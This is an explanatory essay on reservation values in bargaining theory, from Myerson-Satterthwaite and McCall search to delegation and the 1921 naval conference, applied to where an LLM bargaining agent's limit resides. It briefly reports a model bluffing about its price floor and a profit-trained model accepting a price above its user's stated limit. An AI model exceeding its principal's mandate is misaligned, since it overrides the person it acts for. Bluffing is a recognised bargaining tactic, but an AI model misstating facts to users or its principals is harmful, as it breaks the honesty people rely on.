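# Where an AI agent's bargaining limit comes from, and what inspecting its weights can reveal

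## What is a reservation value, and where could an AI agent hold one?

A reservation value is the worst deal a party to a negotiation would accept rather than walk away. When the deal is a price, economists call it a reservation price, which is the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would take. The idea comes from bargaining theory, which economists developed for people, firms and states. It now matters for software too, because developers have begun to build agents on large language models and let them haggle for someone else. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) mentions one called FishBargain, which its developers tested with real sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace.

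A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets, and on the text it receives when it runs, so an agent built on one could hold its limit in either place. Anyone with a copy of the weights can inspect them for as long as they like. If the limit is in the weights, an opponent with a copy might work out, before talks begin, the worst deal the agent would accept. The copy would not contain a limit given only in the agent's instructions.

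### A bag of rice

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a study of language models that bargain with each other, starts with the example of a one-kilogram bag of white rice. The buyer can get the rice on the open market for $2.00, and the seller can sell it there for $1.00. The market is each party's outside option, which is what it gets if it leaves the negotiation. The buyer has no reason to pay this seller more than $2.00, and the seller has no reason to take less than $1.00, so these are their reservation values.

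An outside option and a reservation value can be different numbers. If the market were an hour's drive away, the buyer might sensibly pay the seller in front of them $2.30. Harvard's Program on Negotiation teaches the two as separate steps on its page *reservation price*. The negotiator lists the alternatives, values each one, picks the best, and only then calculates the walk-away point. When the alternatives are uncertain, that calculation depends on the negotiator's beliefs about them as well as on prices.

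The zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that both parties prefer to walking away, here those priced between $1.00 and $2.00. Bergemann and colleagues define it as the interval from the seller's limit, *s*, to the buyer's limit, *b*, provided that *b* is at least as large as *s*. At a price *p*, the buyer gains *b* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *s*. The gains always add up to *b* − *s*, here one dollar, which economists call the surplus. A price of $1.50 gives each side 50 cents, and a price of $1.90 gives the seller 90 cents and the buyer ten. If the buyer could find rice elsewhere for 90 cents, there would be no zone, and the right outcome would be no deal. About 35 per cent of the scenarios that Bergemann and colleagues generate have no zone, so an agent should not close every sale in their tests.

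### Why hidden limits sink good deals

Each party's limit is usually private information. The other party can only guess at it, and both have a motive to keep it that way. A seller who knew that the buyer would pay up to $2.00 could hold out for $1.95, so the buyer does better by claiming a ceiling of $1.40. For the same reason, the seller does better by claiming a floor well above $1.00.

Language models readily bluff about their limits. In one negotiation that Miceli-Barone and colleagues reproduce, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 played a baker with a floor of $1.32 for a loaf of bread. It told the buyer that it could not go below $2.30, and sold the loaf at that price. The bluff did not prevent a sale because the buyer's limit was $2.64. If the buyer's limit had been $2.00, the same claim could have ended the talks and lost 68 cents of surplus.

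Better bargaining rules cannot, in general, remove this loss. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves this for one buyer, one seller and one object. Each party knows its own value for the object and treats the other's as an independent random draw from a known range. The two ranges overlap, so either party may value the object more. Either may stay out if it expects to lose, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no set of rules produces a trade in exactly those cases where the buyer values the object more. Roughly, a buyer with a high limit will reveal it only if honesty leaves the buyer as well off as pretending to have a lower one, and the same holds in reverse for the seller. The payments needed to keep both honest exceed what the trades bring in.

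Their worked example can be restated for rice, with each party's limit equally likely to fall anywhere between $1.00 and $2.00. Under the best possible rules, a sale happens only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 25 cents. One game that achieves this has both parties name a price at the same moment and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least the seller's. When both play rationally, a seller with a limit of $1.40 asks for about $1.52 and a buyer with a limit of $1.60 offers about $1.48, so they make no deal, although $1.50 would have suited both. In this example, 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades fail in this way. These are the trades with the least to gain, so the loss is only about 16 per cent of the total surplus.

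The theorem is easy to cite in cases where its conditions fail. In their experiments, Miceli-Barone and colleagues draw the rice seller's limit from $1.20 to $2.10 and the buyer's from $2.10 to $3.00. The ranges meet only at $2.10, so a posted price of $2.10 would serve every pair, and the theorem gives no reason to expect any deal to fail. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop a different assumption, that the amount of money an object is worth to someone does not depend on how much money they have. They find that efficient trade then becomes possible in some cases, for example when the parties' preferences do not respond too strongly to their private information.

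James Fearon, a political scientist, found the same structure in war. In Fearon (1995), *Rationalist Explanations for War*, two states divide $100. Either can fight instead, at a cost of $20 to each, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is the outside option, and it is worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if state A wins with probability *p* and the two sides' costs are *c*A and *c*B, the peaceful bargains are those that give A a share of the stakes between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. Because fighting always costs something, such a bargain exists as long as the states do not enjoy gambling and can divide the prize. Fearon tries to explain why rational leaders sometimes fight anyway.

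Part of Fearon's answer is that states have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. If each state is sure that it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could discover the mistake by comparing what they know, but each stands to gain by exaggerating its strength or resolve. In Fearon's model, when declarations carry no penalty, the state making the demand therefore asks for the same amount whatever its opponent declares. His historical example is July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin.

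The rest of the answer is what Fearon calls a commitment problem. Two states may know each other's limits perfectly and still fight, because one would have reason to break an agreement later and nobody could enforce it. Revealing a bargainer's limit would not prevent this kind of failure.

### The parts of a language-model agent

An AI agent has several parts, and its limit could in principle be stored in any of them. The weights are set first, during training. They determine how the model turns input into output, and they stay the same between conversations unless someone trains the model again. Qwen3-8B, a small open model that both groups of bargaining researchers trained further, has about eight billion weights.

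Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the tokens, or fragments of text, that go into a model when it produces its output. For a bargaining agent, this means the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), the other side's messages and offers, any documents the agent has looked up, and the results of its earlier actions.

As the model applies its weights to the context, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations. These are specific to that context, so the same model produces different activations when its instructions contain a different price.

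The scaffold surrounds all of this. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and keeps its state between steps. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" only for the system prompt, tool descriptions and output format, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and carries out its requests. The distinction matters little for locating a limit, since a developer can change either one without changing the weights, so "scaffold" here covers both.

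### From an instruction to an accepted offer

Bergemann and colleagues built a simulator that lets us follow a single limit through these parts. For example, a user might write, "Buy me a kilo of rice. The shop down the road has it for $2.00."

The scaffold copies the $2.00 into the system prompt, along with the agent's role, a description of the item and the formula for the buyer's gain. In this simulator, the prompt also lists the steps for every decision: identify the limit, recall it, calculate the gain, then decide. When the model processes this text, the figure affects its activations and, through them, the words it produces. The model first writes out reasoning that the seller never sees. It then writes a tool call, a line of structured text that triggers an action in the software, such as making an offer of $1.20.

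The simulator parses that line, registers a binding offer, and adds the result to the agent's context for the next turn. The seller counters at $1.80. The model repeats the routine, finds a gain of 20 cents, and either counters or calls the tool that accepts. If the seller will not go below $2.20, an agent that follows its instructions rejects the offer or calls another tool that ends the negotiation, and the user walks to the shop. The negotiation is limited to ten rounds, with at most three tool calls per turn.

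The $2.00 figure started in the user's message and then moved to the system prompt. It shaped the model's activations during the run but never entered the weights, which were identical before and after the purchase. The scaffold could also have held the limit and enforced it. In this simulator, a buyer with a limit of $2.00 can accept $2.20, and the program completes the sale and counts it as a violation. A developer could add a few lines of code that compare every acceptance with the user's figure and block any above it. The agent as a whole would then have a firm limit of $2.00, even if the model inside it were easily persuaded to pay more. A scaffold with a memory file could also carry the figure over to next week's shopping without changing the weights.

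### The claim, and two ways to read it

The claim that an agent's limit arises mostly at run time can now take a compact form:

*r* = *f*(weights, context, scaffold)

Here *r* is the worst deal the agent would actually accept, and *f* is the whole process that leads from its inputs to its decision. The activations are not a separate input because the weights and the context determine them. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so *r* is more precisely the price beyond which the agent becomes more likely to refuse than to accept. It can also differ from the figure in the prompt, which is an input to *f*. Experiments are needed to measure how closely agents keep to that figure.

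The weights fix much of the function that determines the agent's limit, including whether the model treats "$2.00" as a ceiling or a suggestion and how far a persistent seller can shift the limit. The function's inputs come from information supplied at run time. Similarly, someone who has studied a tax form knows exactly how income turns into tax owed, but can't tell what a neighbour owes without knowing the neighbour's income.

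The prompt in the Miceli-Barone study contains a blank for the agent's reservation price, which the software fills in for each negotiation. Each of the five models in the main comparison went through 320 negotiations, with newly drawn limits each time, but the weights stayed the same.

Weights probably carry some information about limits, contrary to a strong reading of the claim, so an opponent who had studied them would guess better than one who had not. The same study prints two negotiations over five kilograms of salt in which the buyer's prompt set a limit of $6.17. With the original Qwen3-8B on both sides, the deal closed at $5.84. After the researchers had trained the model to maximise its profit, the buyer agreed to $6.50, above its own limit. Two transcripts prove little, given the randomness, but they show how a change in the weights alone could move *r*. The weights could also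 supply a limit when instructions are vague. An agent told only to "get me some rice at a decent price" has to get a ceiling from somewhere, and unless it looks up prices, the obvious source is what it learned in training about the cost of rice.

The weak reading is that weights alone do not determine a limit. To show this for a given agent, it is enough to find two contexts in which the same weights lead to different values of *r*, and such contexts exist for any agent that follows its instructions even loosely. The claim holds for agents as people ordinarily build them, but not for every possible agent. A developer could train a model to refuse any price above $2.00 whatever its prompt contained, and that limit would be in the weights.

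An opponent would mostly care about something between the two readings: how far knowing the weights narrows the range of limits the agent might have. Close study of a model might reveal that it tends to give up a tenth of its limit under pressure, but it would not reveal whether that limit is $2.00 or $2 million.

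## How do outside options and beliefs set the point at which a bargainer walks away?

The rice buyer could read a limit off a shop's price tag, but most bargainers have to estimate what walking away is worth. Someone selling a used piano doesn't know what the next caller will offer, and a state that breaks off talks doesn't know whether it would win a war. These estimates change with the bargainer's circumstances and beliefs, even when what the bargainer wants stays the same.

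### Walking away to look for another offer

Suppose callers come to see the piano one at a time and each makes a single offer. Finding each caller costs the seller *k*, in advertising and lost evenings. She believes each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and she wants to end up with as much money as possible.

McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, solved this problem for an unemployed worker who receives wage offers. The best policy is to refuse every offer below some cut-off, *R*, and take the first one above it. The cut-off equals what the seller can expect to clear by searching on, because she shouldn't accept less than that or turn down more. If she searches once more, she pays *k*. She then either gets an offer better than *R* and takes it, or finds herself back where she was, with a prospect worth *R*. In symbols:

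*R* = −*k* + the expected value of whichever is larger, the next offer or *R*

Subtracting *R* from both sides gives the search rule:

*k* = the expected amount by which the next offer exceeds *R* (counting zero if it falls short)

At the right limit *R*, the cost *k* of one more offer equals the expected gain from it. For offers spread evenly from 0 to 100, the chance of beating *R* is (100 − *R*)/100, and an offer that beats it does so by (100 − *R*)/2 on average. The expected gain is the product of the two, so *k* = (100 − *R*)²/200. If each caller costs 2, *R* is 80, because one offer in five beats 80, by an average of 10, for an expected gain of 2. If each caller costs 8, *R* is 60. The piano and the seller's tastes are the same in both cases, but her limit is 20 lower in the second because finding a caller costs more.

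Her beliefs about the market matter just as much. If each caller costs her 2 but she thinks offers run only from 0 to 50, her limit is about 36 by the same calculation. If she thinks they run from 40 to 60, her limit is about 51. The average offer is then 50, the same as when her limit was 80, but the narrow range leaves little chance of an unusually good offer, so she has less reason to wait for one.

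The seller may also have a fallback. Suppose keeping the piano is worth 70 to her. If each caller costs 8, searching is worth 60, so she shouldn't advertise, and her limit for a neighbour who asks about the piano is 70. If each caller costs 2, searching is worth 80, and the fallback doesn't affect her limit. McCall used the same comparison to argue that some people stop looking for work because what they can live on without a job is worth more to them than the search.

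All of these limits depend on what the seller believes, even if she is wrong. McCall showed that an overoptimistic searcher holds out too long. If offers actually run from 0 to 90, a seller who thinks they run to 100 will still insist on 80. She expects to see five callers but needs nine on average, and after paying for them she nets about 67. If she had known the true range, she would have set her limit at 71 and netted 71 on average.

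A sensible seller would learn from the offers she gets. Suppose she starts out thinking the market is equally likely to be strong, with offers from 0 to 100, or weak, with offers from 0 to 50. Any particular offer below 50 is twice as likely in the weak market, so after three of them she should put the chance of a weak market at eight in nine. Her limit has dropped a long way, although her tastes haven't changed. McCall sketches a model in which the searcher revises an estimate of the wage distribution after every offer and the cut-off moves with it. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) showed that simple cut-offs remain the best policy for a large class of learning rules. The piano seller's rule falls outside that class. After her three low offers she should accept 45 but refuse 55, because 55 would prove that the market is strong and that 80 is worth waiting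 for.

Real alternatives also differ from one another. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) models them as closed boxes, each with its own range of possible rewards and its own cost of opening. A box's reservation price is the reward in hand that would make the searcher indifferent between opening the box and leaving it shut. The best policy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once the best reward found exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

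When a box holds either a fixed prize or nothing, and delay doesn't matter, you find its reservation price by dividing the cost of opening it by the chance of success and subtracting the result from the prize. Suppose the seller has a standing offer of 75 and two dealers left to try. The first will pay 90 with probability one half, and approaching him costs 5, so his reservation price is 90 − 5/0.5, or 80. The second will pay 100 with probability one tenth, and approaching him costs 4, so his is 60. She should hold off on the 75 and try the first dealer. If he says no, she should take the 75 without trying the second, because her limit has fallen from 80 to 60. In Weitzman's model, the searcher generally tries the options with the highest reservation prices first, so her limit falls as the search goes on.

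### Walking away to fight

Sometimes the alternative to a deal is a contest, as in Fearon's account of war. The smallest share of the prize that a state would accept there is

*R* = *p* × prize − cost of fighting

where *p* is the state's own estimate of its chance of winning. If the prize is worth 100 and fighting would cost 15, a state that puts its chance at 0.6 has a limit of 45. If an intelligence report then persuades its leaders that the chance is only 0.4, the limit falls to 25. They value the territory as much as they did the day before, and they dread the war no more. A plaintiff deciding whether to settle a lawsuit can do the same sum with the likely award and the legal fees.

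The formula also shows how far two sides can disagree before a deal becomes impossible. Suppose war would cost each side 15, and each rates its own chance of winning at 0.6. They can't both be right, but each side's limit is 45, so together they require only 90 of the 100 and can still agree. If each rates its chance at 0.7, both limits rise to 55 and no division will satisfy both. With these costs, the two estimates can add up to as much as 1.3 before the zone of possible agreement disappears.

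### What a bargainer would accept today

A bargainer who expects a better offer in the next round may refuse one that is already better than walking away. A refusal therefore doesn't prove that the offer was below the bargainer's reservation value, which is the least it would accept if the only alternative were to leave. The least it would accept today also depends on what it expects from further bargaining.

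In Ariel Rubinstein's standard model, surveyed in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), two players take turns making offers, with no deadline, and each round of delay makes any agreement worth less to both. Suppose they are dividing 100, and a share received in the next round is worth 90 per cent of the same share now. Neither player has an outside option, so each has a final limit of zero.

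Suppose the proposer's share is *x*. If the other player refuses, that player becomes the proposer in the next round and gets *x* then, which is worth 0.9*x* today. The first proposer therefore offers 0.9*x*, the least the responder will accept. The two shares add up to 100, so *x* + 0.9*x* = 100, which gives the proposer about 52.6 and the responder about 47.4. The responder would refuse 47 today, but would accept 1 if the only alternative were to leave with nothing. As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches 50-50.

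Patience changes these figures but not the final limits. When offers are rapid and one player discounts the future at twice the other's rate, the more patient player gets two thirds, but both would still accept almost nothing if they had no other choice.

Watching an agent bargain may not reveal its limit. In Bergemann and colleagues' simulator, which stops after ten rounds, an agent might refuse an offer in round three because its limit is tight or because it hopes for a better offer in round four. The worst offer it would accept matches its final limit only at the last possible offer.

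Designers of automated negotiators already treat an agent's reservation value separately from its beliefs about the opponent. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (2024) presents an algorithm that computes the best sequence of bids from these two inputs, for agents that keep their reservation values private. An agent with a good fallback can risk more ambitious bids because it loses less if the negotiation fails. Two agents with the same reservation value can still make quite different offers if their beliefs about the opponent differ.

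### When an outside option changes the price

Suppose an academic economist has a firm job offer from another university. Muthoo (2009) points out in *Outside Options* that her preferred university must pay her at least the wage in that offer, but that it is far from clear whether she will get more. A better outside option always raises a bargainer's final limit, but doesn't always improve the deal.

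In the earlier example, two equally patient players divide 100 by making very rapid offers, and without outside options they split it 50-50. Suppose one player, Ann, now has an alternative worth 30, which she can take after refusing any offer from the other player, Bob. Her final limit rises from 0 to 30, but the split stays at 50-50. Bob has no reason to believe a threat to leave, because he knows she would be giving up 50 to get 30.

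If Ann's alternative is worth 60, she would leave rather than take 50, so Bob has to give her 60 and keeps 40. He doesn't have to give her more, because if she demands 70, he can refuse and offer 60 on his next turn, and she would get no more by leaving. Economists call this the outside option principle. An outside option changes the deal only if it is worth more than its holder would get by bargaining without it, and then the holder gets what the option is worth.

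Many economists had modelled outside options differently, using a formula that John Nash proposed in 1950. Nash's solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get if they disagreed. If Ann's disagreement payoff is 30 and Bob's is zero, Ann's share is the *x* that maximises (*x* − 30)(100 − *x*). She gets 65, which is her 30 plus half of the remaining 70, and Bob gets 35. With an option worth 60 she would get 80, not 60.

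Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the two predictions against each other in the laboratory. They report that the outside option principle did well compared with the conventional use of Nash's formula.

The 65-35 split can still be right, depending on how Ann might come to receive the 30. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares bargainers who are in a hurry with bargainers who fear that the talks will break down. If Ann gets 30 only by choosing to leave, the outside option principle applies. If some outside event might end the talks after any refusal, leaving Ann with 30 and Bob with nothing, then 30 belongs in Nash's formula as her disagreement payoff. Ann then doesn't need to threaten anything, because Bob would lose more from a breakdown than she would. When the risk of breakdown is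 small and is the only reason to hurry, the split is close to 65-35.

The outcome also depends on when a player can leave. In Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's analysis, a player can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to persuade them to stay. If players can instead leave as soon as their own offer is rejected, an offer can serve as an ultimatum. Avner Shaked found that this version has several equilibria, and the other side believes the ultimatum in only some of them. In *Opting Out*, Sloof (2005) compared the two arrangements in an experiment and broadly confirmed the prediction that the first proposer does much better when proposers can leave after a rejection.

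An outside option can be uncertain because it may itself be a negotiation. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller with two possible buyers, one who values the good at, say, 100 and another who values it at 60. The outside option principle predicts a sale to the first buyer at about 60, since the seller could get nearly that much from the second. This prediction holds if nobody's behaviour depends on earlier failed talks. If behaviour can depend on them, any price from 50 to 100 is possible, even when all three players are rational, very patient and fully informed about each other's values.

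The low prices come from expectations about where the seller will go next. If everyone expects her to return to the same buyer after a failed negotiation, the buyers hardly compete, so the second buyer's 60 is of little use to her and the price can fall to 50. The first buyer may instead pay close to 100 if he expects that refusing would send the seller into long, fruitless talks with his rival and delay his own purchase. Abreu and Manea show that the usual prediction holds again if such extreme patterns are ruled out. Even so, the value of the seller's alternative depends on how she expects everyone to behave if the current talks fail, as well as on the buyers' valuations.

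### Stable tastes and changing limits

Some inputs to these calculations, such as a person's caution or impatience, tend to be stable. If lasting traits like these determined the limit, someone who knew them well could predict it.

Patience provides a good test, because it has a large effect. *Lecture 4* (2014), a set of course notes on labour-market search, gives the search rule for a worker who collects some income while looking and keeps any job for good. The lowest acceptable wage, minus that income, equals the expected gain from the next offer multiplied by β/(1 − β). Here β, the discount factor, is what a dollar in the next period is worth today. For wage offers spread evenly from 0 to 100, the rule gives these limits:

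| Income while searching | Impatient worker (β = 0.5) | Patient worker (β = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 63 |
| 40 | 52 | 73 |
| 60 | 66 | 79 |

With no income, the patient worker holds out for more than twice as much as the impatient one. But an impatient worker with an income of 60 holds out for more than a patient worker with none. Knowing a worker's patience therefore narrows the range of possible limits, but it doesn't reveal the worker's benefits or the wages on offer. Likewise, someone who knew only that a worker's limit was about 65 could not tell whether the worker was patient or impatient.

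Attitudes to risk affect the limit in a similar way. Suppose a plaintiff's case will bring either 100 or nothing, ignoring legal fees. If the chance of winning is 0.6, a plaintiff who cares only about the average payoff would settle for no less than 60. A more cautious plaintiff, who values money by its square root, would settle for 36, because 36 for certain is worth as much to that person as the gamble. If the chance of winning were 0.8, the cautious plaintiff's limit would be 64, which is higher than the first plaintiff's limit at 0.6.

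The point at which a bargainer walks away depends on its patience and caution, the offers available, the cost of finding them and the chance of winning. For an agent that bargains for someone else, the last three are mostly facts about its principal's situation. Any patience or caution that training leaves in a language model would enter the calculation in the same way as any other bargainer's.

Some tastes do fix a limit almost on their own. If a collector wouldn't sell a painting at any price, market news wouldn't change that limit, and anyone who knew this about the collector would know the limit. The calculations above apply to bargainers who would trade at some price and who compare a deal with what they could get elsewhere.

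## Whose limit does an agent carry when it bargains for someone else?

Suppose the seller who values her piano at 70 now sends her nephew to bargain for her. She would accept 70, but she tells him not to sell for less than 80. He suspects that she would rather sell than lose a buyer over a small sum, so he believes he may go down to 75.

Her true reservation value is 70, the limit in the mandate is 80, and the limit the agent acts on is 75. Whether the piano can be sold depends on which of these numbers the buyer meets:

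| Most the buyer would pay | Seller in person (70) | Agent who obeys the mandate (80) | The nephew (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | Deal possible | Deal possible | Deal possible |
| 78 | Deal possible | No deal | Deal possible |
| 72 | Deal possible | No deal | No deal |
| 65 | No deal | No deal | No deal |

If the buyer would pay up to 78, the nephew helps his aunt by stretching her instructions, because any price he gets is above 70. If the buyer would pay only up to 72, he walks away from a sale she would have welcomed. If he had to phone her before refusing any final offer, she could still accept it, and her limit of 70 would decide the outcome.

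The worst deal an AI agent would actually accept, *r*, corresponds to the nephew's 75. The principal's own limit is an input to the agent's decision only if it appears in the agent's context or scaffold.

### Why the seller says 80

An agent who earns a fee only if the piano sells loses the whole fee when talks fail, but little or nothing when the price drops by five. He will want to concede sooner than the seller would, and a floor of 80 lets him do so at any price down to 80. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* examines how a seller who hires an intermediary could write a contract that gives the intermediary the right incentives and also gains the seller an advantage over the buyer.

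The nephew might also let the number slip. If he knows only 80, he can't give away 70.

A stricter floor can also raise the price. Suppose the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 90. The buyer knows the nephew's floor, *m*, and either pays exactly that or leaves. The seller gains *m* − 70 on a sale, and the chance of a sale is (90 − *m*)/40. Her average gain is the product of the two, which is largest when *m* is 80. She then gains 10 a quarter of the time, for an average of 2.5. With a floor of 70, the piano would sell half the time, but she would gain nothing.

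The higher floor loses every buyer whose limit is between 70 and 80, another quarter of the total, although a sale to any of them would have suited both sides. It also works only if the nephew sticks to it. If buyers find out that he will accept 75, they will pay 75, and her average gain falls to about 1.9.

### Tying the agent's hands

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked how a buyer could convince a seller that he would pay no more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. He answered that the buyer should make it true. In one of his examples, a board of directors authorises an agent to pay $16,000 "but not a cent more". The directors can't meet again for several months, and the agent can't exceed his authority. A seller who knows all this and prefers $16,000 to no sale does best to accept. An agent with full discretion would do worse, because the seller could hold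 out for $19,000 and expect him to pay.

The house is still worth $20,000 to the firm, but the firm can't pay more than $16,000 until the board meets. Schelling wrote that commitments like this change the "true" reservation prices for all practical purposes.

The tactic works only if the instructions are difficult or impossible to change, and the other side can see both the instructions and how rigid they are. Schelling applied the same reasoning to governments. A president who negotiates under a law that Congress has no time to amend holds a firmer position than one who is free to get the best deal available.

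A commitment can fail if someone has the power to cancel it. Schelling imagined a buyer who makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can offer the person on the other side of the bet a small sum to call it off. If that person refuses, the seller can threaten to sell at $16,000, in which case the bet pays nothing.

Both sides can also commit themselves at the same time. If the seller has already made a binding promise to take no less than $19,000, the two commitments are incompatible and there is no sale. Schelling pointed out that this can happen by accident when people bargain by post and their final offers cross.

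### Instructions the other side cannot see

Most principals keep their mandates private, so they fail to meet one of Schelling's two requirements. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that a contract between principal and agent can't work as a commitment when outsiders can't see it, if two conditions hold. Everyone must know that some contract would solve the usual problems between the two, such as getting the agent to work hard, and the principal and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. Hiring an agent then adds no new Nash equilibrium outcomes, which are outcomes where each side's plan is the best reply to the other's.

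In the house example, a seller who can't see the board's resolution will demand the same price whatever ceiling it sets. If the seller's final demand is $18,000, a firm that values the house at $20,000 does better to let its agent pay that much, because a secret ceiling of $16,000 would only lose the house. Katz added that his conditions typically fail in practice. When they fail, terms that a principal writes only to motivate the agent or to share risk may commit the agent as a side effect.

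Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, replied that the outsider often knows there is a delegate, even without knowing the terms of the delegate's contract. In their example, a proposer can make a low offer, keeping $5 and giving the responder $1, or a high offer, which reverses the amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder without a delegate will accept $1 rather than get nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer.

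The responder can instead pay a delegate to play, under one of two contracts. A "weak" contract rewards the delegate for accepting any offer. A "tough" contract rewards the delegate only for accepting a high offer or refusing a low one. If the proposer can read the contract, the responder chooses the tough one and gets $5, less the cost of the delegate.

A proposer who can see only that there is a delegate has to guess whether the delegate is weak or tough. A low offer earns the proposer $5 from a weak delegate and nothing from a tough one, while a high offer earns $1 from either, so the low offer is worth making if the chance of facing a weak delegate is at least one in five. There are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires no delegate because the proposer would probably assume the delegate was weak. In the other, the responder hires a tough delegate and gets the high offer.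 Koçkesen and Ok consider the outcome with a delegate more reasonable, since nobody would pay someone else to accept the $1 they could have accepted themselves.

In an ultimatum game experiment in *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001), responders got a smaller share when they used delegates whose terms the proposer couldn't see. Proposers apparently thought the delegates would be more willing to accept tough offers. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) had shown in theory that hidden delegation can help, depending on whether the principal gives the delegate incentives or direct instructions, whether the parties meet repeatedly, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement.

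Koçkesen and Ok assume that nobody changes the contract once bargaining starts. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) drop that assumption in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*. Refusing a low offer forfeits $1, so after such an offer the principal and the delegate can both gain by revising the tough contract and sharing that dollar. The proposer expects this and makes the low offer. When revision is free and both the principal and the delegate can see the offer, the tough contract's advantage disappears, even if the proposer could read the original contract.

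Some of the advantage can survive if revision is difficult. Gerratana and Koçkesen find that, in some games, revision is difficult enough if the person who must approve the change can't see the other side's move. That person may refuse because they can't tell whether a low offer has really arrived or the request is a ploy to get better terms. *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* models a seller's intermediary who can interrupt the talks to renegotiate, and finds that the time this takes preserves part of the advantage. Schelling's directors are useful to the buyer because they can't meet for months. If they could vote by telephone that afternoon, the seller could ask for $18,000 and wait for them to approve it.

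### Japan's instructions in 1921

At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the United States could read Japan's mandate. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the conference by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 78 large warships between them and keep fleets in the ratio 10:10:6. The Japanese delegation, under Admiral Baron Kato, wanted a 10:7 ratio between the American fleet and its own. A small codebreaking bureau in New York, run by Herbert Yardley, was reading the cables between the delegation and Tokyo.

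*The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a National Security Agency history, highlights a cable that Tokyo sent to Kato on 28 November and Yardley's staff decoded by 2 December. It told Kato to avoid a clash with Britain and America and authorised him to accept 10:6 if pressed. Yardley, a lifelong poker player, remarked that stud is not very difficult "after you see your opponent's hole card". Hughes kept pressing, and Japan agreed about a week later.

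*Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985), a master's thesis based partly on the decrypts, describes a list of fallback positions in Kato's instructions. He was to seek 10:7, then 10:6.5. After that he could accept 10:6 if Japan kept its new battleship *Mutsu* in place of an older ship and the powers reduced or froze their Pacific fortifications. Tokyo wanted him to avoid Hughes's original 10:6 if possible. In the final deal Japan accepted 10:6, but it kept the *Mutsu* and got a freeze that covered the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, so it did better than the ratio alone suggests.

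These limits changed during the talks. According to Markle, Japan had no guidelines on naval ratios when the conference opened. The delegation proposed 10:7 in a cable to Tokyo on 16 November, and three days later Tokyo replied with variants from 10:7.5 to 10:7. The list of fallbacks followed on 28 November. In the second week of December, Tokyo dropped 10:7 and asked for the fortifications freeze in return. Reading Kato's mind on the opening day would have revealed no official minimum ratio. A week later the minimum was 10:7, and by the end of the month it was 10:6.

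Japan's true reservation value may have been even lower than 10:6. On 1 December Kato warned Tokyo that the conference would probably fail if American and British opinion turned against Japan. He expected a naval race to follow, which would leave Japan with a fleet less than 60 per cent the size of America's, and he considered that worse than any outcome under discussion. By his reasoning, a ratio slightly below 10:6 could have been better than leaving, although Tokyo had not authorised one.

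Historians disagree about how much the decrypts mattered. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* gives them most of the credit, although it warns at the start that the story may be "only 80 percent true". NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) calls them "of mixed importance", because some arrived late and repeated what the newspapers had already printed. It still credits them with helping American negotiators bring Japan to its minimum position.

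Markle argues that they mostly confirmed a plan Hughes already had. On 23 November the American ambassador in Tokyo reported that the Japanese government strongly wanted an agreement and that he saw no reason for large concessions. On 27 November, the day before Tokyo sent its list of fallbacks, Hughes replied that he would stand by his original proposal.

Those dates are good evidence that Hughes didn't get his position from the 28 November cable, though he had been receiving other decrypts since the summer. It is harder to know whether he would have kept that position through a long deadlock if he hadn't seen Japan's instructions. On 2 December Kato told him that the Japanese government and parliament supported 10:7. Markle accepts that the decrypts and the ambassador's reports helped Hughes judge how seriously to take such claims.

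### What a delegate can reveal

If Hughes had been able to examine Kato instead of the cables, he would have learned what Tokyo had told Kato and how Kato meant to use it, but not what Tokyo would decide next. Tokyo could have kept the lower positions to itself and sent them one at a time. That would have slowed the talks, and it would not have protected Japan from someone reading the cables.

The user of an AI agent can withhold their real limit from it. Someone who would pay $2.00 for a bag of rice can write $1.80 in the instructions. An opponent who could examine every part of the running agent might find the $1.80 and any tendency to exceed it, but would not find the $2.00. The user can also raise the stated limit in the next message.

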